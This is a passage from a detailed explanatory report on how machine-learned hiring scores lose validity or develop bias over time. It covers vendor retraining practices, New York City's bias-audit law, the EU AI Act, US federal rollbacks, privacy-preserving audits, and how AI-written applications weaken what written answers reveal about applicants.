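That evidence is hard to collect. SHL's rule of thumb is that a study comparing scores with job performance needs roughly 100 to 300 people for an ordinary test, and perhaps ten times as many for an AI assessment because it uses so many more features. Very few employers could find 1,000 to 3,000 newly rated employees every year. Between these studies, a vendor could rely on other evidence, such as a review of whether the content still fits the job, but the yearly refresh would then have weaker support than the original model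 had.

### One model in use for ten years

At least one machine-learned score, from the 2016 study that began this line of research, has been in use long enough to need upkeep. According to Campion, software scored the application forms of candidates for professional jobs, including their written accounts of past accomplishments, and did so as well as a highly trained human rater. It recognised leadership, for example, from phrases about leading a group, project, class or board. The employer saved about $200,000 a year in raters' time.

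Campion and Campion (2025), in *Introducing and Maintaining Machine Learning Selection Systems*, follow the system through its next ten years with the same employer. Over 30 hiring waves, it processed 77,000 candidates and the employer hired 3,000 of them, an average of about 2,600 candidates and 100 hires per wave.

The system was updated and maintained in those years, so its long use is no evidence that an employer can leave a model unchanged. It isn't strong evidence for updating either, because an employer might reasonably keep a system that saves $200,000 a year and whose scores agree with its raters' scores, whether or not the system predicts performance as well as it once did.

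An employer of this size could test whether validity has fallen. If it had performance ratings for all 3,000 hires, it could compare the first 1,500 with the last 1,500. Each group would be slightly larger than the 1,400 per period that the insurer would need to detect a fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The test would still be harder than it sounds, because hiring only one candidate in 26 severely restricts the range of scores among those hired.

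### Does a scheduled refresh help?

The vendors present no results to support their case. SHL sells the service it recommends, and it gives no validity figures from before and after a refresh. Its timetable is evidence that it takes maintenance seriously, but it doesn't show customers whether last year's refresh made the scores better, worse or just different.

Retraining can make scores worse. The newest data may come from fewer people than the original data did, or from supervisors who mark some groups down. Even when retraining does no such harm, the same answers might earn 64 in December and 66 in January, on either side of the insurer's cutoff. Yearly retraining also makes long-term evidence harder to collect. The supervisors' key could build up a record because it stayed the same from one study to the next, but a model that changes every year never has a long record.

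A vendor could test a retrained model by running the old one in the background for a year. Both would score the same applicants, but only the new model's scores would count in hiring decisions. The vendor could later check which model had better predicted the performance of those hired.

Supporters of monitoring reasonably argue that waiting for proof harms applicants. With 100 new ratings a year, the insurer would need 14 years to collect the 1,400 it needs. If 1,000 people apply each year, the model will have scored 14,000 of them by then. The ratings will never include the applicants it wrongly rejected, who have the most reason to complain.

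This argument is convincing for monitoring a score before anyone has shown that it is decaying, but much less convincing for automatic retraining. The insurer would need as many years to prove that a refresh had helped as to detect a decline, and a bad refresh harms applicants too. A large vendor with 50 clients of the insurer's size, and jobs similar enough to combine, would receive 5,000 ratings a year, enough to detect both a decline and a recovery fairly quickly. The missing figures therefore count against the vendors more than they would against a single employer.

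Hirevue's policy of changing a score only for a clear reason fits this evidence better than an automatic yearly refresh. Hirevue also allows pausing a faulty model and rescoring the affected applicants with a corrected one. SHL's timetable has no such step, and a yearly refresh alone helps only people who apply after it.

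## The case for outside audits of real hiring outcomes

Vendors that monitor their own models, and employers that revalidate models they have bought, are checking scores they depend on. Auditors, regulators and civil-rights advocates distrust this arrangement because a vendor that finds a fault may lose a customer, and an employer that finds one may face a lawsuit. Rejected applicants have the strongest reason to look for faults but no way to do so.

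Advocates of outside audits also want to measure the whole hiring process, because applicants go through all of it. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a résumé parser that is unbiased by itself may still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cutoff. If older applicants stop passing the screening for jobs at the insurer's call centre, an auditor can detect this by counting applicants and passes at each stage, without examining the model.

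Comparing pass rates is also faster. A hundred applicants from each group can be enough to reveal a gap, while the insurer would need many years of ratings to detect a fall in validity. Pass rates include rejected applicants as well.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

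The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison wouldn't use the insurer's cutoff of 65, so it could miss a gap that appears only among high scorers. The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied.

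Auditors normally have to use results from real applicants, but they can combine several employers' data. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few real results, auditors can use test data and explain why.

Combining data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose 60% of 500 men and 42% of 500 women pass at the insurer, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor's other clients have 4,500 applicants of each sex, and half of each group passes. In the combined data, 51% of men and 49% of women pass, so the insurer can publish a ratio of 0.96.

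### How the audits have worked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. The law probably covers the insurer's cutoff, since nobody reads applications that score below 65. An employer that shows recruiters the score as one factor among several could decide that it needs no audit.

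The audits that employers did publish are often weak. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 of them that found opaque methods and missing demographic data. Some auditors reported the demographic make-up of the applicants who advanced, which reveals little about how many qualified people from each group the tool filtered out.

Official enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps because applicants did not know that software had scored them.

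This poor record is mostly evidence about a law that lets employers decide whether they are covered and places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. It doesn't show that a well-enforced audit would fail.

Even a thorough audit under this law would not test validity. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass every group at about the same rate, so it would do well in the audit. ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026), an article for recruiters, calls validation the missing safeguard. It advises employers to get evidence from vendors that scores predict job performance, then run their own studies and repeat them over the years.

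### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires monitoring after sale. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the vendor, must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The deployer, here the employer, must monitor the system in use, report risks to the provider and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

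*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) counts checks for discriminatory results as part of this monitoring, but the Act does not specify how to do them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Dana applied in March and got her first rating in December. By then, an employer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the logs from her application.

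The Act relies on outsiders less than New York's law does. Vendors of hiring software do their own conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. No independent body takes part, although regulators can demand the documents later. A vendor that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment, unless it planned for the changes in the original one. That exception may well cover scheduled yearly retraining.

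### The Uniform Guidelines and the federal retreat

US federal rules have linked hiring outcomes to validity since 1978, when four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They are also the source of the four-fifths rule.

The guidelines also require the evidence to be current. They set no expiry date for a validity study, but changes in the job and in the relevant labour market both count in deciding whether it is out of date. If the score had adverse impact, and the insurer's applicants and work had both changed since the vendor's study, the insurer would have good reason to commission a new one. If the score had no adverse impact, the guidelines would not require any study, however old the model was.

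The federal government is now abandoning this approach. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws against disparate impact, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Under these laws, an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes without proof that it intended them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, then directed the dismissal of its pending disparate-impact complaints, the law firm Ogletree reports. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination instead, according to *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*, by the law firm AGG.

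In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. Its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It objects especially to the validity evidence they require, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that relates scores to performance. In its view, aptitude tests and similar procedures should be presumed job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

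If courts adopted that standard, a loss of validity would rarely matter in a lawsuit, because a score whose correlation with performance had fallen from 0.30 to 0.10 would still have a plausible connection to the job. But the opinion doesn't bind courts or change the statute, and SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel also didn't analyse age discrimination, so the opinion doesn't address an age claim by the call centre's older applicants.

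Law360 reports that the rescission of the EEOC's interpretive guidelines went to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the EEOC's projected dates as November 2026 for the final rule withdrawing them and January 2027 for the rule to take effect. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule is still formally in effect in December 2026, though the EEOC, which would enforce it against private employers, has stopped pursuing such cases. The OPM, which oversees federal hiring, has already removed the guidelines from its own regulations but still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on an analysis of the job.

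It is less clear how long employers will have to keep records. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the White House's regulatory office extended the duty to keep data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex until June 2029. The EEOC plans to propose ending its record-keeping rules, but an employer that deleted its records early could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

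SIOP (2025) strongly opposes withdrawing the guidelines without a modern replacement. It expects that doing so would worsen hiring decisions and leave employers with a patchwork of court rulings and state rules. Its members earn part of their income from validity studies, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the warning about a patchwork already looks correct.

### State rules

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell people when they use it. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make employers keep the systems' data for four years, which is long enough to compare Dana's score with several of her ratings. Neither state's rules require an audit, but in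 California an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

Sharma and Molamohammadi describe Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as requiring both developers and employers to document impact assessments and to notify the state's Attorney General within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes. They give its starting date as June 2026, but Colorado had already postponed the act once, so employers should check its current text and date before planning around it.

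National Law Review expects the strictest state or city to set the practical standard for employers that hire nationwide. That standard may not last, because the 2025 executive order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

### What the vendor knows and what the employer knows

Suppose the pass rate for the insurer's applicants over 50 falls from 50% to 40% in June. The vendor knows that it installed a new transcription program on 1 June, but it doesn't know the applicants' ages or how well the people hired are doing. The insurer can find out both, and it knows that it began advertising remote work in May, but it hasn't been told about the transcription program. The vendor could reasonably blame the drop on the new applicants, and the insurer would have no evidence to contradict it.

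Sharma and Molamohammadi find this division throughout the industry. Employers often get only a high-level summary of a tool they are legally liable for, while vendors see little of how it performs at each client. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that an auditor may need, but have no duty to share it. Vendors also update components and retrain models during the year, and existing rules don't make clear which changes require a new audit.

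They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the combined system, even if everyone cooperated. This seems too pessimistic for a case like the insurer's. The vendor could run April's recordings through both the old and new transcription programs. If older applicants' scores fell only with the new program, the software would be at least partly responsible. If both programs gave the same scores, the insurer should look at who applied in June. The test needs a dated list of software changes, a working copy of the old program, the recordings and the applicants' ages. An outside auditor with access to all of these could run the test, and an employer could require that access in its contract.

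A lawsuit may give applicants some access to the data behind their scores. ERE describes a class action that job seekers brought in January 2026 against the vendor Eightfold. They say Eightfold compiled profiles of them without notice or consent, which would break the law on consumer reports such as credit checks. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media, and the claims are unproven. If the job seekers win, applicants might be able to see and correct that data. This would help someone whose résumé the software had misread, but one person's file can't reveal a difference between groups.

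### Measuring group outcomes without sharing the sensitive data

Auditors need to know which group each applicant belongs to, but this information is hard to obtain lawfully in Europe. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is an exception, but applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer. The AI Act permits the use of such data to find bias during development, but not during later monitoring. Before the Digital Omnibus was final, He and colleagues found the same gap in the draft.

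Their solution is multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations calculate a result from data that neither shows the other. It would work as follows:

1. The hiring platform sends each applicant to a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre, under a pseudonymous identifier.
2. The applicant can give their ethnicity or other details there, or decline. The third party turns the answer into a number. People who decline get a dummy number, so the employer can't tell who answered.
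3. The third party adds a random number to the applicant's number and sends the total to the employer. It keeps the negative of the random number as its own share and deletes the original answer.
4. The employer supplies the scores and hiring results. The two computers then work jointly on the shares, leave out the dummies and produce only group totals, such as the proportion of each group that passed.
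5. The software adds margins of error and displays the results on a dashboard.

The method works because the random numbers cancel out. Suppose three people pass, two women coded 1 and a man coded 0, and their random numbers are 58, 17 and 90. The employer holds 59, 18 and 90, totalling 167. The third party holds −58, −17 and −90, totalling −165. The two totals add up to 2, the number of women who passed, but neither list shows which of the three are women. The full protocol draws its random numbers from a far larger range and needs extra steps to handle several groups.

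The protocol matched an ordinary calculation on artificial data, apart from tiny rounding differences. InfoJobs, a Spanish job site whose staff co-wrote the paper, then ran it on 1,778,532 applications to 8,429 job offers from the first half of 2024. The run took about 46 minutes, but building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. That effort is reasonable for a platform with over 10 million candidates, but hardly for an insurer that hires 100 people a year.

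The trial showed that the computation is practical, but it did not test whether applicants would take part. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to give. Its oldest age group was everyone over 37, so results for people in their forties could hide a falling pass rate among people in their fifties. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the team struggled to set legally meaningful thresholds for different jobs, which limited the method's use for automatic alerts.

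Low participation would weaken the results. If 100 women apply, all give their details and 42% pass, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If only 30 of them answer, the margin rises to about 18 points. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. The legal argument that consent is valid depends on asking applicants after they know the hiring decision, and those who were rejected may be less willing to help.

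The privacy protection has limits too. The third party sees each answer before splitting it, so applicants must trust it to delete the original and not collude with the employer. Group totals can also reveal individual answers. The dashboard allows daily monitoring of single job offers, so if one person applied on Tuesday and the count of women rose by one, anyone watching would know that applicant's sex. Monthly totals for larger groups would reduce this risk but delay warnings.

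None of this tests validity either. One of the dashboard's measures compares outcomes for qualified people across groups. There are over a million applicants, too many to assess by hand, so the industry team expects to use algorithmic matching scores to decide who counts as qualified. If those scores are biased, the comparison will miss some of the bias it is meant to detect.

### What employers object to

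Employers complain about the cost of reporting, and the EEOC now agrees with them. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1, a yearly form on which larger employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. The EEOC said the form's "substantial burdens" outweigh its marginal benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It estimates that employers spend 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year on these reports.

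The EEOC (2026) held a hearing in August on the proposal to rescind the EEO-1 form. SHRM's *EEOC Hearing on EEO-1 Rescission* reports that even employer associations warned that investigators and plaintiffs would keep asking for the same information, but without a uniform federal format. The form counts employees, not applicants, so it cannot show a hiring score's selection rates. Ending it could still affect outside audits because Local Law 144 takes its list of groups from the form.

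Small employers have a better objection, because they may have too few applicants for an audit of their own, and an audit that combines several employers' data can miss a problem at one of them. A sensible compromise would be to combine data only across similar jobs and report separately on any employer with enough applicants.

Employers also worry that an audit will produce evidence against them. National Law Review advises them to keep analysing their data, but through lawyers, so that the results stay privileged. This is reasonable advice for an employer, and it supports the auditors' argument that employers will not volunteer bad results. Two employers using the same faulty score may therefore never learn of each other's findings.

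The hardest objection is that acting on an audit may be illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An insurer that retrained its model only to raise one group's pass rate could face a similar claim from applicants in another group.

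The law still provides for a better remedy. Even on the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading, applicants can win by showing that an equally effective procedure with less disparate impact was available. An employer could look for such a procedure itself and apply it to everyone, although the opinion also treats neutral changes as discriminatory if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. The employer would be in a stronger position if it could show that the old score no longer predicted performance, or that the new one predicted it better, but an audit that only counts who passed can't provide that evidence.

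## Does a changing applicant pool make a score less valid?

A validity coefficient can fall even though the score predicts each applicant's performance as well as before. To tell whether the score has got worse, an analyst also has to check the prediction line, which shows the average performance expected at each score. A flatter line means the score has become a worse guide to performance. If only the coefficient has changed, the cause is a change in who is applying, and a new model will usually not help.

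Many changes in the applicant pool affect neither the regression line nor the validity coefficient. For example, if twice as many women apply to the call centre, but they perform as well as men with the same scores and their scores vary as much as men's, both stay the same.

### When applicants become more alike

Suppose scores at the call centre have a standard deviation of 10 points, supervisors' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and validity is 0.30. An applicant who scores 10 points higher than another will get a rating 0.24 higher on average (0.30 × 0.8). Now the experienced agents from the closed rival apply, and the standard deviation of scores falls to 7. A 10-point difference in scores still predicts a 0.24 difference in ratings, but fewer applicants differ by that much. Other influences therefore account for a larger share of the variation in ratings, and the validity coefficient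 falls.

If r₁ is the old coefficient and u is the new spread of scores divided by the old, the new coefficient is

r₂ = u r₁ / √(1 − r₁² + u² r₁²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the ratings into two parts. With the old variance set to 1, the score accounts for r₁² and everything else accounts for 1 − r₁². A change in the spread of scores multiplies the score's part by u² and leaves the rest unchanged. The new correlation is the square root of the score's share of the new total. For r₁ = 0.30 and u = 0.7, this gives 0.21/√0.954, or 0.215. If the spread instead grows by a factor of 1.3, the correlation rises to 0.38, although the score is no better than before.

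The insurer gains less from the score when applicants become more alike. Hiring from the top half of the scores used to raise the average rating by about 0.19 compared with hiring at random, and now raises it by about 0.13. Retraining can't reverse this loss if the applicants really are more alike in what the score measures. The insurer would have to measure something else on which they still differ.

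The formula assumes that the relation between score and performance is a straight line, that ratings scatter equally widely around that line at every score, and that the new applicants fall on the same line as the old ones. The rival's agents might not meet these assumptions. If experience improves performance only for the first two years, and most of these agents have five to fifteen years, the score will keep adding points for years that make no difference. Its validity will then fall further than the formula predicts, even though the effect of experience on performance has not changed. Retraining on the new applicants would help in this case, because the developer's data included too few veterans to show that the line levels off.

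Qualifications can also bunch together because the way they are measured has changed. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with many tasks that AI can do, such as writing and coding, and it rose more where homework counted for more. In a model that uses grades, more applicants would be tied at the top. The range restriction formula would understate the loss of validity, because an A earned with AI help is also weaker evidence of what the student can do.

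### When the mix of jobs changes

Suppose a vendor's score has a validity of 0.40 for retail cashiers and 0.10 for hospital admissions clerks. If average scores, average ratings and their spreads are the same in both jobs, the correlation between scores and ratings across all the vendor's data is the average of the two validities, weighted by the number of people in each job. With 80% cashiers, it is 0.34 (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10). If the vendor then signs up several hospitals and the share of cashiers falls to 20%, the correlation falls to 0.16.

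The pooled figure has more than halved without any change within either job, so the vendor has no reason to change the model for cashiers. The vendor should either stop selling the model to hospitals or build a different one for clerks.

Differences between the jobs' averages can also make a pooled validity figure too high. Suppose there are equal numbers of cashiers and clerks, and the validity is only 0.10 in each job. Clerks score one standard deviation higher than cashiers and also get ratings one standard deviation higher, perhaps because hospital supervisors are generous. The gap between the jobs adds 0.25 to the covariance of scores and ratings and 0.25 to the variance of each, so the pooled correlation is (0.10 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.28, nearly three times the validity in either job. The increase doesn't help an employer choose between applicants, because clerks and cashiers don't compete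 for the same post.

If the hospital supervisors are harsh instead, and rate clerks one standard deviation lower, the pooled correlation is −0.12. A vendor's score could therefore appear much more or less valid because of one new client's rating habits. The vendor should calculate and publish the correlation separately for each job, and a customer should ask for the figure for its own kind of work.

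### When the job needs something else

In the cases so far, the same characteristics have gone with the same performance. Relation change, where that link shifts, is more serious. Peterson and colleagues describe a "changing task" explanation for declines in validity as employees spend longer in a job, in which the work draws on a different mix of abilities at different stages. A job can change in the same way between one year's recruits and the next.

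Suppose the insurer's score gives equal weight to speed and to skill with complaints. The two are uncorrelated, and each correlates 0.21 with ratings, so the total correlates 0.30. Once a chatbot takes the routine calls, speed stops predicting ratings, while the correlation for skill with complaints rises to 0.30. The old score still gives half its weight to speed, so its validity falls to 0.21. A model retrained on ratings from the new job would drop speed and bring validity back to 0.30.

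Retraining works here because the questionnaire already measured what the job came to require. If the job now depends on checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes, and no question measures that skill, new weights won't help and the insurer needs new questions. There are few measured examples of this in hiring. The main evidence is the biodata keys that lost validity, and changes in the job were only one of several suspected causes.

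### When software writes the application

AI-written answers can also change the relation, and the harm depends on how evenly AI helps applicants. If AI adds five points to every score, the average rises but validity stays the same. But suppose the help varies between applicants as much as their unaided scores did, for reasons unrelated to the job. The spread of scores then grows by 41%, the prediction line becomes half as steep, and a validity of 0.30 falls to 0.21 (0.30/√2).

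Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI help to test coaching and argue that it may benefit employers as well as harm them. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that such help may undermine employers' predictions unless they first decide how it fits into what they are assessing. Only data on performance can show whether the benefit or the harm is larger in a given job.

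The best data come from Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire freelancers for small jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model answer nine questions about an application, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. Tailoring to the job counted double, and near-copies of the same person's other applications earned no points for tailoring. They scored every application from before ChatGPT's release and about 39% of the later ones.

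This measure works like a fixed scoring model because it applies the same rule to old and new applications. Among 8,185 freelancers hired before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star review. Among 1,659 hired after March 2024, an extra point was associated with no difference, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points. The earlier association was weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

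The standard deviation of applicants' scores grew from 2.96 to 4.63, which would have raised the correlation if the prediction line had stayed the same. Freelancers' performance also remained predictable. The time they spent reading the post and writing the application predicted a five-star review almost as well after ChatGPT as before, and their reputation on the site still predicted one.

Galdin and Silbert argue that a tailored application used to show that its writer had made an effort, and that people who made an effort tended to do the job well. The effort was modest, about a minute and a half on average. In April 2023 the site launched a tool that writes an application at the click of a button. Applications written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT, and among the tool's applications, those that took longer scored lower. The text no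 longer showed how much effort an applicant had made, although effort still mattered for the job.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary hiring because the jobs took hours or days, the criterion was a client's star rating, and only people who got the work were rated. Nobody used this score to select anyone. Galdin and Silbert's simulation estimated that if clients learned nothing from written applications, they would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real data, however, the share of jobs completed hardly changed.

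Clients may have responded by giving more weight to other information about applicants. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the launch of the same tool using 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the client) fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among clients who had recently hired for similar work. The correlation between callbacks and freelancers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers.

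Callbacks reflect what clients think, so they aren't a second test of validity, and both studies come from one website. But clients discounted tailored text within weeks, while a scoring model with fixed weights would still have given it higher scores, which is a good argument for monitoring.

Experiments suggest that the loss is smaller elsewhere and depends on who applies. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill and colleagues (2026) gave some participants access to ChatGPT and found that this made employers and start-up investors 4% to 9% less accurate in judging them. But it made judgments of people from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, presumably because AI removed language mistakes that had hidden their ability. An employer that attracts more applicants who write in a second language might therefore learn more from their applications when they use AI, provided the job doesn't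 depend on unaided writing.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to one of four large firms in spring 2024, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters who didn't know which letters had AI help rated the ChatGPT letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The weaker applicants gained most, so the letters were less useful for telling applicants apart. Interview chances did not improve, because recruiters cared most about clarity and motivation, and ChatGPT improved neither. The interview finding may already be out of date, since the students used GPT-3.5 and later models write much better. In a follow-up, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at guessing which letters had AI help.

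When employers score text with a language model, an applicant's choice of chatbot can also add noise to the score. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that AI screening can favour AI-written résumés even when quality is held constant, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the advantage depends on which model wrote the application. The 2025 paper also found that changing the screening model's instructions, or taking a majority vote among several models, greatly reduced the effect.

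### Interviews and unsupervised tests

Recorded and remote interviews are open to the same problem. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* reports that applicants now use software that generates answers during a call. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 people involved in recruiting software engineers. They found skills harder to assess, but most of their organisations hadn't changed their methods. As the paper points out, these findings support the worry that an answer may not reflect the applicant's own reasoning, but they don't show that remote interviews are useless.

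In Campion's experience with highly skilled jobs that have few places, applicants who use AI-generated answers tend to be weaker, and their generic answers don't score well enough to get them hired. In low-skill jobs, Campion expects that AI answers may be good enough to pass and could hide a lack of basic language skills. The insurer's call centre is probably closer to the low-skill jobs, and today's models write answers that are less generic.

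For tests, the evidence so far is more reassuring. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool (2026) compared applicants' average scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes were close to zero and went in both directions. According to the assessment firm Deeper Signals, the data cover more than a million applicants and 27 months on each side of the release, and the tests' design may explain the result, because applicants have little time to copy a question from a timed test into a chatbot.

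Self-reports also suggest that cheating was uncommon at first. In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked 5,675 applicants in 2024 whether they had used generative AI on a real pre-hire test, and fewer than 3% said they had used it on its own. Reported use was higher among 3,356 applicants a year later. Applicants have a reason to hide cheating, so the true figures are probably higher. Those who reported using AI didn't get systematically different job-fit scores.

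However, the average score can stay almost the same even when AI help changes who passes. Podium, a vendor that sells a defence against cheating, estimates from 106,000 test sessions that about one unsupervised candidate in 20 gains a meaningful advantage. Suppose each of them gains one standard deviation. The average then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, and a validity of 0.30 falls to about 0.29. But if the employer sets a cutoff that one in ten unaided applicants would reach, those with AI help make up about 17% of the people who pass.

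The average could also stay the same because two changes cancel out. FutureEd describes a study in which students' success on maths word problems in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to 60% after ChatGPT came out, while their results on unsupervised work improved. If something similar happened to job applicants, their unsupervised scores could stay the same while their unaided ability declined. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but an employer could check by having some applicants retake the test under supervision.

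### How much evidence comes from scores in use

Nobody appears to have published year-by-year validity figures for a machine-learned hiring score that an employer used without changing it. The Freelancer.com study comes closest, because it applied one automated rule before and after a change and compared the scores with performance, but the rule was a research tool. The studies of tests tracked scores and reported cheating but did not link them to later performance. The one system with a ten-year record was updated during that period.

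Even a large dataset can't show whether a score predicts job performance unless it includes performance records. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, with the score and recommendation for each. Such data can show who passes, but not who would do the job well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, discusses a field study in which only some of the people hired had performance records.

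There is almost no direct evidence on whether deployed scores lose or keep their validity. It is reasonable to assume that a model built on supervised tests or work history stays valid until there is a specific reason to doubt it. For a model that relies on writing that applicants do at home, the Freelancer.com result is reason enough to ask the vendor for validity evidence from after 2022.

### Which changes call for a new model

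Suppose an employer finds that its validity coefficient has fallen from 0.30 to 0.21. Any of the changes worked through above could be responsible:

| Cause | Spread of scores | Prediction line within each job | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants have become more alike | 30% narrower | Unchanged | Keep the model |
| The job where validity is 0.40 now supplies 37% of applicants instead of 67%, and the rest apply for one where it is 0.10 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Use the model only for the job where it predicts well |
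| Half of what the score measures no longer matters for the job | Unchanged | 30% flatter | Retrain the model, or write new questions |
| AI help varies widely between applicants | 41% wider | Half as steep | Supervise or replace the questions that AI can answer |

The employer can measure the spread of scores within weeks, because every applicant has a score. Estimating the slope of the line takes as many years of ratings as estimating the coefficient, so an insurer with 100 new ratings a year will often have to act on the spread and on what it knows about the job. Several changes may also happen at once. For example, if applicants become more alike while AI help becomes more uneven, the spread may not change.

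Retraining only partly solves the problem of AI-written text. A model retrained on recent data will give the text less weight and rely more on other inputs, much as the clients on Freelancer.com did, but it can't recover information the text no longer contains. If employees use AI on the job, *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests letting candidates use it too, and assessing how well they check, explain and modify its output.

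An employer could also keep the written part only as a second chance for some applicants. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes admitting applicants without a written report if their observable quality is high enough, and letting some of the rest submit one. At the call centre, applicants with a strong work history would go straight to a recruiter, and some of the others could answer the written questions. This would spare many applicants a task from which the insurer learns little. But those who did answer would still gain from better software, so the insurer would want to confirm their answers in a live conversation before making an offer.

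## How bias can appear when the model has not changed

An unchanged scoring model can begin to pass one group less often than another or to under-predict one group's performance. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this emergent bias only if the result is also unfair. Some new gaps result from arithmetic alone, and retraining would not remove them.

### A fixed cutoff

Suppose that men who apply to the insurer's call centre score 3 points more than women on average, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The gap is then 0.3 standard deviations. If this gap and the cutoff of 65 stay the same while everyone's scores fall, the impact ratio changes a great deal:

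| Average score (men / women) | Position of the cutoff | Men who pass | Women who pass | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 72 | One standard deviation below the men's average | 84% | 76% | 8 points | 0.90 |
| 65 / 62 | At the men's average | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.76 |
| 55 / 52 | One standard deviation above the men's average | 16% | 10% | 6 points | 0.61 |

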